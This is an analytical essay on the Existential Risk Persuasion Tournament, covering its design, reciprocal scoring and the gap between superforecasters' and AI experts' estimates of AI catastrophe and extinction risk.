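# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the disagreement over AI risk

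## How the tournament was built

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier competitions, mostly on geopolitical questions that would be settled within about a year. The others were experts FRI recruited for their knowledge of AI, biological, nuclear or climate risk, or of existential risk in general. Both groups estimated the probability of disasters as far off as 2100, debated their estimates for four months, and could earn money for being accurate and for persuading each other. They disagreed most about AI, and the debate barely narrowed the gap. The way FRI chose and paid participants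 partly determines how much anyone can learn from their forecasts about the chance of an AI catastrophe this century.

### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast attaches a number to a claim that will turn out true or false, such as a 70% chance that it rains in Chicago tomorrow. A single forecast can rarely be proved wrong, because 70% leaves room for a dry day, but over many forecasts a scoring rule can separate people who know something from people who don't. The usual rule in forecasting tournaments is the Brier score, which *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* defines as the sum of squared deviations between the probabilities and the events, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The Chicago forecast puts 70% on rain and 30% on no rain, so it scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it stays dry. Lower scores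 are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5 on every question.

Squaring the errors encourages forecasters to report what they believe. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is 70%. If she reports that, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If she exaggerates to 90% or hedges at 50%, her expected score worsens to 0.50. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

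The Brier score does little to distinguish better forecasters from worse ones on rare events. A person who gave 1% to a disaster that never came scores 0.0002, and a person who gave it 6% scores 0.0072. Identifying the better forecaster from a difference that small takes many similar questions, and human extinction has few similar cases.

Superforecasters became known for their forecasts under this rule. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at predicting world events. One question was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. The questions typically resolved within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, and thousands of people made more than a million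 forecasts. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project recruited thousands of volunteers online, named the top 2% each year superforecasters, and put them on teams together the following year.

### Why FRI wanted both groups

Tetlock later turned to questions that the IARPA contests could not cover. In March 2022 Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock published *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which planned a tournament on the subject and discussed ten difficulties, including whom to recruit. They conceded that nobody knew who would be good at this, and asked how best to blend generalists with specialists. Few specialists have had their probability forecasts scored, whereas superforecasters have been scored only on other subjects and over much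 shorter periods. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expected the useful participants to be people who update quickly on near-term evidence rather than visionaries with a long view.

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gave one reason for the tournament in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that people at congressional hearings and policy workshops on AI assume the risk is big enough to matter, but hardly any of them give an initial estimate. He compared the project to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. FRI wanted a similar set of reference forecasts, so that people could at least say whether they were more or less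 worried than the participants. He added that experts and accurate forecasters "might both be wrong".

### Recruitment and numbers

Tetlock's team first advertised the project as the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament. The sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described a contest in both the accuracy of forecasts and the persuasiveness of the reasons behind them. The organisers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

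More than 500 people expressed interest. That figure comes from the 2025 journal article on the tournament, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, a machine-written comparison of the article with FRI's 2023 working paper. Two analysts sorted applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. Most of the experts FRI accepted worked in university departments, research labs or think tanks.

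The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. FRI's 2025 documents give these figures, but its forum series, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reverses them. Of the 111 people who finished all four stages, 72 were superforecasters and 39 were experts, according to the journal article's footnote as reproduced in *Deep Analysis*. A reader commenting on FRI's 2023 launch post, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Those rates match starting groups of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, whereas the reversed figures would give rates of 10% and 56%.

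Half the experts left before the tournament ended. FRI included dropouts' forecasts in the relevant analyses, which limits the damage to its estimates, but by the later debates superforecasters outnumbered experts by nearly two to one.

### The questions

The XPT defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction as humanity dying out or the world population falling below 5,000. FRI asked about the risk of each from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other causes, and from all causes combined.

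The threshold for a catastrophe is very high. In their plan for the tournament, Karger and colleagues described a hypothetical war in the 2030s, fought with nuclear and biological weapons, that kills at least 600 million people, around ten times the toll of the Second World War. With about eight billion people alive, 600 million deaths would not meet the threshold. Neither definition covers a future in which people survive in large numbers but permanently lose control of their affairs, which many writers on AI would call an existential catastrophe. The XPT's forecasts are therefore not directly comparable with estimates of "existential risk" in that wider sense.

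Most of the other questions concerned shorter-term developments, including AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear arsenals. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters, counts 59 questions in the tournament, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* counts 172. Both probably describe the same list. FRI asked many questions for several dates, so a question about extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100 can count as one or three. The ratio of the two totals, a little under three to one, is consistent with this explanation.

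### Four stages

First, each participant forecast alone. This gave FRI a record of what people thought before anyone had argued with them.

In the second stage, FRI put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups, where they discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. The mixed teams went through the questions again, and then everyone submitted new individual forecasts. A fourth and final round of deliberation followed, and forecasts closed on 31 October 2022. Participants kept their own probabilities throughout and teams never had to agree on a number, so FRI can measure how far each side moved.

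The tournament kept experts and superforecasters apart at first so that an expert's own view could be distinguished from one she had picked up from a confident generalist. The journal article *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) traces this staged design to the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. According to the passages that *Deep Analysis* quotes, the XPT differed from Delphi in that participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage and saw one another's forecasts and reasons earlier than Delphi panels usually do.

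Teams also wrote rationales setting out the evidence and arguments for their forecasts, and FRI paid bonuses for persuasive ones. The aim, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, was to encourage rationales that "boosted the predictive accuracy of others' forecasts", so a rationale that persuaded people to adopt a less accurate forecast should earn nothing. That rule is sensible for a question about 2024, because someone can eventually check the answer. Nobody can do that for 2100, so the organisers needed another measure.

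### Paying for answers that nobody can check

FRI could reward accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, but a prize that depends on the state of the world in 2100 would do little to motivate forecasters. For questions reaching beyond 2030, the XPT therefore relied on reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had worked out the method the year before in *Reciprocal Scoring*. In its original form, the organiser recruits people with strong track records, splits them into independent groups, and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to another group's median (the middle forecast when all are ranked in order).

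Forecasters in the XPT gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what others would forecast. For example, a virologist might forecast whether an engineered pathogen will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, then predict how other forecasters would answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. She gives her own probability, 5%.
2. She predicts the superforecasters' median, 2%.
3. She predicts the experts' median, 6%.

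Once the forecasts are in, the medians are 1% and 8%. Under the squared-distance rule that the 2021 paper proposes, she gets 1² + 2² = 5 penalty points. A colleague who assumes everyone thinks as he does and writes 5% for all three answers gets 4² + 3² = 25. FRI can calculate these scores within days. Karger and colleagues called this method "shadowing" because it pairs every question about the distant future with one about other people's forecasts, which resolves almost at once.

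The virologist's own 5% is not part of that calculation, so she has no reason to shift it towards what she expects others to say. But the payment also gives her no direct incentive to estimate it carefully. The hope is that predicting what thoughtful people will conclude takes much the same work as figuring out what is true.

The 2021 paper uses a small game to argue that rewarding agreement can produce careful forecasts. Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium because nobody gains by deviating alone, so agreeing without effort wins the same prize as agreeing after careful work. But if Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie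 know that somebody in the game does, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer, only the 500 million equilibrium remains.

A more general version treats the truth as an unknown number θ. Each forecaster puts in effort *e* and receives a private signal θᵢ, drawn from a normal distribution centred on θ with variance 1/*e*, so that more work brings a sharper signal. She then chooses her forecast *f* to maximise

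U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f̄ is the average forecast, α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize and C(*e*) is the burden of putting in effort *e*. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes, with weight α/(α + π), and what she expects the others to say, with weight π/(α + π). If everybody's signal is an unbiased reading of the same truth, then θᵢ is her best guess of both the truth and the others' forecasts, so she reports it. A larger prize then increases her effort without biasing her forecast.

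This result depends on her believing that the other forecasters are unbiased. If she thinks they run too high by some amount *b*, the same algebra moves her best report to θᵢ + *b*π/(α + π), and a larger prize then moves her answer further from what she believes. Karger and colleagues were aware of this danger, but argue that betting on the others' bias is a losing strategy in a panel of people with proven records. That argument covers at best half of the XPT's panel, because FRI chose the experts for their knowledge and not for their forecasting records. The two groups also held different medians on AI after months of shared argument, which makes it hard to see both as unbiased estimates of the same truth. A participant could predict both medians perfectly without knowing which was closer to the truth.

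Private knowledge is another weak point. Under the original rule, a specialist who has read something no one else has seen does better by leaving it out of her forecast. The 2021 paper proposes large teams that talk freely. If each of 50 people on the other side has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reasoning works for an obscure newspaper article, but less well for a judgement that takes ten years in a field to acquire, which is the kind of knowledge experts are recruited for. The paper also discusses laziness and collusion between friends on opposite teams, and its countermeasures include visible contributions to team discussion and tighter anonymity.

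### The evidence for reciprocal scoring in 2022

When the XPT began, the main test of the method was an online experiment in the same 2021 paper. In early June 2021, the researchers asked 1,284 people (after exclusions) to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and the price of oil. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first competed for $100 prizes based on how accurate their forecasts were. The second competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third, a control group, was told that winners would be drawn at random.

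The two groups given an incentive did about equally well. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median participant scored −0.53 with ordinary scoring and −0.52 with reciprocal scoring, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median in the control group, which had no incentive, was −0.34. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of uncertainty as well as their central guess, reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03), but still clearly better than no incentive. The second result probably deserves some weight when the question involves small probabilities of extreme outcomes.

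This is decent evidence that trying to guess what good forecasters think makes ordinary people more careful. It is weak evidence for the XPT's purposes, because the questions resolved in under four weeks and the participants were predicting the answers of a separate panel of superforecasters, not one another's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, considers that set-up closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring. In the paper's other study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies or bundles of policies would change American COVID-19 deaths. Nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that the government never adopted, so according to the review, that study demonstrates how to run the method but cannot show that the answers were right.

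In their plan for the tournament, Karger and colleagues called reciprocal scoring a "silver standard", below the gold standard of real outcomes. They wanted people to treat such measures with caution until the measures had proved useful, for instance by predicting things that could later be checked.

### What the organisers hoped to learn, and what reviewers queried

The XPT was partly a test of that idea. FRI wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether accuracy on short-term questions goes with any particular view of the long-term ones. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it also planned to compare accuracy on questions due in 2024, 2030 and 2050, and to find out whether writing persuasive rationales, or predicting other participants well, is an early sign of a reliable long-range forecaster. FRI was therefore paying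 people for a skill while still trying to find out whether that skill is linked to accuracy about 2100.

The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes open reviews of research, released two evaluations of the tournament paper in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). *Deep Analysis* lists issues from the Unjournal's summary, including whether FRI had framed the prediction questions well, whether its choice of "experts" was reasonable, how it handled dropouts, the risk that seeing earlier forecasts anchored later ones, and how best to elicit probabilities of rare events. The list also includes a direct criticism of the lack of training. In their own plan, the organisers had warned that it was risky to have even experienced professionals answer these questions unprepared, and had proposed practice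 with probabilities below 1%.

The framing of the questions may have affected the forecasts. In a separate survey of the public, FRI found that asking for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of as a percentage lowered the answers by about six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the launch post, thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, since most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That seems plausible, but even a much weaker effect could be larger than the difference between 1% and 6%.

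FRI acknowledged that the experts who signed up were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter on the launch post suggested that the scientists who agreed to take part might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, because months of arguing about the future without hourly pay is a familiar hobby for superforecasters but an odd commitment for a working scientist. The commenter proposed putting the same questions to a comparison group of equally busy academics from unrelated fields.

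## What the two groups predicted about AI

When the tournament closed, the median AI expert thought there was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster thought there was a 0.38% chance. For an AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. Most of the figures below come from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI. The experts' medians for all causes come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and their nuclear median comes from a reader's comment under that post. A dash means that these sources give no number.

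| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| | Experts, several fields | – | – | 20% |
| Extinction, any cause | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| | Experts, several fields | – | – | 6% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
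| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| | Nuclear experts | – | – | 0.55% |

The experts differ from row to row. On AI, 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts answered (29 experts for extinction), while there were 14 nuclear experts. The all-cause rows combine experts from several fields. Dividing the 3% by the 6% therefore doesn't give the share of extinction risk that experts attribute to AI, because different groups of experts gave those two numbers.

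Medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for all causes. The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters such as asteroids sum to about 0.47%, less than half their 1% median for extinction from any cause.

### How the gap changes with the date and the outcome

The ratio between the two groups' forecasts of extinction from AI is smaller for later dates. The AI experts' median forecast is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. Superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of their extinction risk for the century after 2050, compared with a little under two-thirds for the experts.

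Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median forecast for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how deadly they thought each kind of catastrophe would be. The result is about 18% for AI and under 2% for nuclear weapons. The AI experts' medians give 25% for AI.

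Many teams doubted that AI could kill nearly everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Hadshar quotes one team that pointed to the two million inhabitants of the Sahara. This argument, one of the main ones in the tournament, applies far more to extinction than to catastrophe. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar rough figures for how often an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, at 18% and 25%. They mostly disagreed about whether AI would kill at least 10% of humanity in the first place.

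In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2120 at 0.1% from nuclear war and 10% from AI. His nuclear figure is close to the superforecasters' 0.074%, but his AI figure is 26 times theirs. The comparison is inexact because the superforecasters' figures cover only extinction by 2100, while Ord's also include other existential catastrophes and extend 20 years further.

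### Disagreement inside each group

FRI published the individual forecasts, which vary enormously within each group. For the probability of AI extinction by 2100, the highest superforecaster's answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding six superforecasters who answered exactly zero. They presumably meant "negligible", since nobody can rule extinction out completely. Among superforecasters and experts combined, again excluding zeros, the middle 90% of answers run from about one in a million to 37%.

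Most of the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, but two were far lower. Their answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 general existential risk specialists' answers for 2100 differed by only one or two orders of magnitude.

Some of this variation makes little practical difference, since one in a billion and one in a trillion are both low enough to ignore. But the difference between 0.1% and 50% is substantial, and AI experts themselves disagree that widely, so a median of 3% doesn't represent a consensus in the field.

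The participants who did best at predicting others' forecasts (reciprocal scoring) gave lower estimates of AI risk. In the top fifth of each group, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five experts. The medians for AI catastrophe were 1.82% and 3%. However, Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social circle whose members had often discussed forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts.

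### People worried about AI were worried about everything

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests that they didn't base each estimate purely on knowledge of the subject.

There are some innocent explanations. The risks overlap, and several teams listed engineered pathogens and nuclear war among the ways AI might kill people. Someone who expects governments to handle crises badly has a reason to raise every estimate. Some people may also be comfortable writing 0.0001%, while others rarely go below 1%. A commenter under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested temperament, meaning a strong general belief that the world is or isn't dangerous.

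The nuclear figures fit the idea of a general difference in outlook. FRI found that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war when it measured the gap in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, the gaps are nearly the same, even though the evidence on the two subjects is very different. The AI experts' extinction median is 7.9 times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' is 7.4 times. Specialists in any danger may overrate it, or superforecasters may go too low on every unprecedented disaster. With only 14 nuclear experts, the similarity could also be luck, but some of the disagreement about AI probably comes from how the groups judge risks in general.

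### When they expected powerful AI

Someone who doubts that very powerful AI will exist this century has little reason to fear that it will kill everyone. FRI asked about the arrival of such AI in several ways, and the answers depended heavily on how FRI defined it.

The least demanding target was "advanced AI". Forecasters gave the year in which a single, publicly known system would be able to do all of the following:

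- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems at the level of a job interview
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less

Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100, but only nine of them answered.

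Both groups also predicted when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The median forecasts of the five AI experts who answered were 9%, 46% and 87%.

FRI asked more directly in a closing survey from November 2022 to February 2023. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that changes the world about as much as such systems would. The superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, and the AI experts' was 20%. FRI defined transformative AI economically, as AI that produces a year in which world GDP, after inflation, is more than 15% above its previous annual peak. World output normally grows by around 3% a year. Superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance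 by 2070, and AI experts gave it 15%. The survey had no prizes for accuracy and no group discussion, and OpenAI released ChatGPT early in the survey period.

These answers don't fit together well. In the same survey, superforecasters gave a median 3% chance of growth above 15% by 2100, but 3.75% by 2070. AI experts gave 5% by 2100 and 15% by 2070. An event can't be less likely to happen by a later date, and if everyone in a group had followed that rule, the group's medians would have followed it too, so some people must have contradicted themselves. About 38% of superforecasters also agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only 26% gave it at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070.

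I would therefore treat the 3.75% as a sign that most superforecasters considered explosive growth very unlikely, and put no weight on the decimals.

### What their own inputs imply

FRI also examined these timelines using a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, of when transformative AI might become affordable. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using comparisons with biology such as the computation a human brain performs. These comparisons are the "biological anchors" that gave the model its name. She then forecast how quickly cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and more efficient algorithms would make the training affordable.

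The XPT included questions close to those three inputs. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' answers into the model in place of Cotra's. The main differences were these:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
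| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The amount of computation that the largest project can buy depends on both spending and price. At Cotra's rates of change for the two, it doubles about every 15 months, and at the superforecasters' rates, about every 33 months. Over 25 years, it would grow by a factor of about a million at Cotra's rates and about 540 at the superforecasters'. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but their question was about image recognition, where progress may be easier than for a general system.

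With the superforecasters' median inputs, the model gives a probability of transformative AI of about 20% by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's own inputs give 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The superforecasters' slower forecasts therefore make transformative AI arrive later in the model, but 35% by 2070 is still more than nine times the 3.75% they gave when FRI asked them directly.

A second model gave similar results. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, released its Direct Approach model in May 2023. It estimates the computation required using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, instead of the biological comparisons. Hadshar found that the superforecasters' inputs implied a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Inputs from experts of all kinds implied 65%, although the experts' direct answer was 16%.

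Neither comparison proves that the superforecasters were confused. They supplied only some of the inputs to Cotra's model and never endorsed her estimate of how much computation transformative AI needs, which strongly affects the result. The model estimates the chance that enough computation is affordable, and a forecaster can accept that estimate while doubting that anyone will know how to use that computation to build transformative AI. Several teams argued that deep learning had fundamental limits and that AGI would need a new breakthrough. Cotra also defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution, and such an impact could perhaps occur without 15% economic growth in a single year.

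The comparison does show that slow forecasts for hardware and spending can't by themselves justify 3.75%. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that even if the computation Cotra thought sufficient became affordable by 2070, there would be only about a one in nine chance of explosive growth. Most of the superforecasters' scepticism must therefore come from other parts of the argument.

### How much of the gap timelines explain

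In the closing survey, FRI asked both groups to forecast extinction risk assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. If the groups disagreed about extinction only because they disagreed about when AGI would arrive, these forecasts should converge. The first row below gives the tournament forecasts of only those who answered the survey, so it differs slightly from each group's full median.

| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
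|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk and triples the experts', but the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' only falls from about 9 to 6. The experts also consider AGI itself more likely, at 20% against the superforecasters' 13%, a ratio of about 1.5. Multiplying 1.5 by 6 gives roughly the original ratio of 9. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, disagreement about whether AGI will arrive accounts for about a fifth of the gap, and disagreement about what happens once it exists accounts for the other four-fifths.

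Timelines explain more of the gap when the forecasts are about transformative AI instead of AGI. Experts thought transformative AI four times as likely as superforecasters did, and assuming it happens reduces the ratio between the two groups' extinction estimates to 3, so timelines account for half the gap or slightly more. I find the AGI forecasts more informative because they cover more of the risk. Multiplying each group's chance of AGI by its chance of extinction given AGI gives 0.13% for superforecasters and 1.2% for experts, well over half of their overall estimates. The same calculation for transformative AI gives only 0.04% and 0.45%. Oddly, experts also saw less danger given transformative AI than given AGI. One possible reason is that a year of record GDP requires a functioning economy, so assuming it rules out some of the worst outcomes.

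All of these products are rough, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the individual products. For example, three forecasters might put the chance of AGI at 90%, 20% and 0.1%, and the chance of extinction given AGI at 0.1%, 20% and 90%, respectively. Both medians are 20%, and their product is 4%. But the forecasters' individual products are 0.09%, 4% and 0.09%, so the median is 0.09%. A proper calculation would multiply each forecaster's answers before taking the median.

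The medians are also sensitive to who was sampled. Each expert median comes from 21 to 23 AI experts, so a couple of different answers could move it noticeably. The superforecasters were a larger group, but their median for extinction caused by AI still fell from 0.38% to 0.225% when the sample was restricted from 88 to the 78 who took the survey.

The wording is a more serious difficulty. In the tournament, FRI asked about extinction caused by AI, but in the conditional question it asked about "human extinction" without naming a cause. If respondents took that literally, their answers should be compared with their forecasts of extinction from any cause, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Each group gave the same figure after assuming AGI by 2070, so on this reading the assumption didn't change either group's forecast. Many respondents probably had AI in mind, since the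 question was about AGI, but FRI's data can't show how many. On either reading, the experts' forecast after assuming AGI by 2070 is about six times the superforecasters'.

The answers for 2200 suggest that timing matters in another way. When the deadline moves from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction given AGI rises from 1% to 3%, while the experts' rises only from 6% to 7%. A superforecaster who imagines AGI arriving in the late 2060s leaves about 30 years for it to cause extinction before 2100, and may expect the world to change slowly even after it arrives. Experts seem to have expected that if AGI was going to kill everyone, it would probably do so within a few decades.

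## The case for trusting the superforecasters

Someone who trusts the superforecasters would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 near 0.38% rather than 3%, but can still consider AI a priority. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks and how they would assign 100 new researchers, and Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave AI the largest share of both. They put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only in the closing survey, when FRI asked them to allocate $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks.

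### Their record against specialists

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said the superforecasters have been accurate before, "so maybe we should update based on the beliefs of the superforecasters". Luck doesn't explain that accuracy, because people who forecast well tend to go on doing so, and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) therefore describes forecasting skill as a stable trait.

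Specialist knowledge has often added little to the accuracy of forecasts. In the late twentieth century, Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events one to five years ahead. According to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), specialists in that project struggled to beat experts from other fields. When forecasting leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators, they even had trouble beating a rule that assumed events would keep happening at their usual rate.

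A more famous claim is that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts, who could read secret material, by about 30%. The figure became public through a leak to the newspaper columnist David Ignatius, and much of the data behind it is still classified. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, an online review of the evidence, originally credited the win to superforecasters, but its revised text credits the Good Judgment Project's best aggregation method, a formula for combining many people's forecasts. The analysts traded on an internal prediction market, in which prices serve as probabilities, so some of the advantage may have come from the formula. According to a comment in the online discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, prediction markets of forecasters and of experts performed about equally well. The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their specialties,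 since a person who studies the Horn of Africa could bet on the price of the rouble.

These contests covered a few years at most. Tetlock and colleagues also scored a small set of forecasts that ran for 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last outcomes were known in 2022. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 and everyone else 0.057. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092, a difference that chance could easily produce).

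Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they study, because alarm makes a field look important. Everyone overestimated the risk of proliferation, but the specialists overestimated it less than the others. This result counts against discounting the AI experts on the ground that specialists exaggerate.

The samples were tiny, with 15 proliferation specialists across both years. Participants also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of the answers were zero. Above all, the non-specialists weren't superforecasters, so the study can't show how superforecasters would have done. It does show that expertise can help with 25-year forecasts on one subject and not on another, and nobody knows which of those subjects AI resembles.

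Forecasters with good records also don't always give low estimates of AI risk. A commenter under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* named several who had done especially well in another contest, including a team called Samotsvety and the forecasting website Metaculus. Both gave higher estimates than the typical superforecaster in the XPT. Hadshar lists Metaculus at 1.9% for extinction by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median.

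### The people who best predicted others

In both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts were less worried about AI in their forecasts for both 2050 and 2100. The table compares each group's median with the median of its top fifth.

| AI risk | Group | Whole group | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2050 | Superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| | AI experts | 1.1% | 0.08% |
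| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| | AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | Superforecasters | 0.73% | 0.46% |
| | AI experts | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| | AI experts | 12% | 3% |

The fifth of experts who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave a lower median for extinction by 2100 than the superforecasters as a whole. The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters' overall, but less than three times when only the top fifth of each group is compared. Hadshar considers it plausible that skill at predicting others goes with accuracy in general, and argues that if so, "it would justify giving more weight" to these people.

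Among the experts, the less worried ones scored better. The usual reply, that superforecasters outscored experts only by predicting one another's forecasts, doesn't explain this.

People tend to assume that others think as they do, which might explain why optimists about AI risk seemed better at predicting others' views. Suppose one participant puts extinction from AI at 0.01%, another puts it at 10%, and each expects both groups to agree with them. The groups' actual medians were 0.38% and 3%. Under the squared-distance rule from the 2021 paper on reciprocal scoring, measured in percentage points, the optimist gets about 9 penalty points and the pessimist about 142, though neither knows anything about other people's views. A rule that measured errors as ratios would favour the pessimist. In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues report that people who strongly believed in AI risk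 did overestimate others' long-range forecasts, which fits this explanation.

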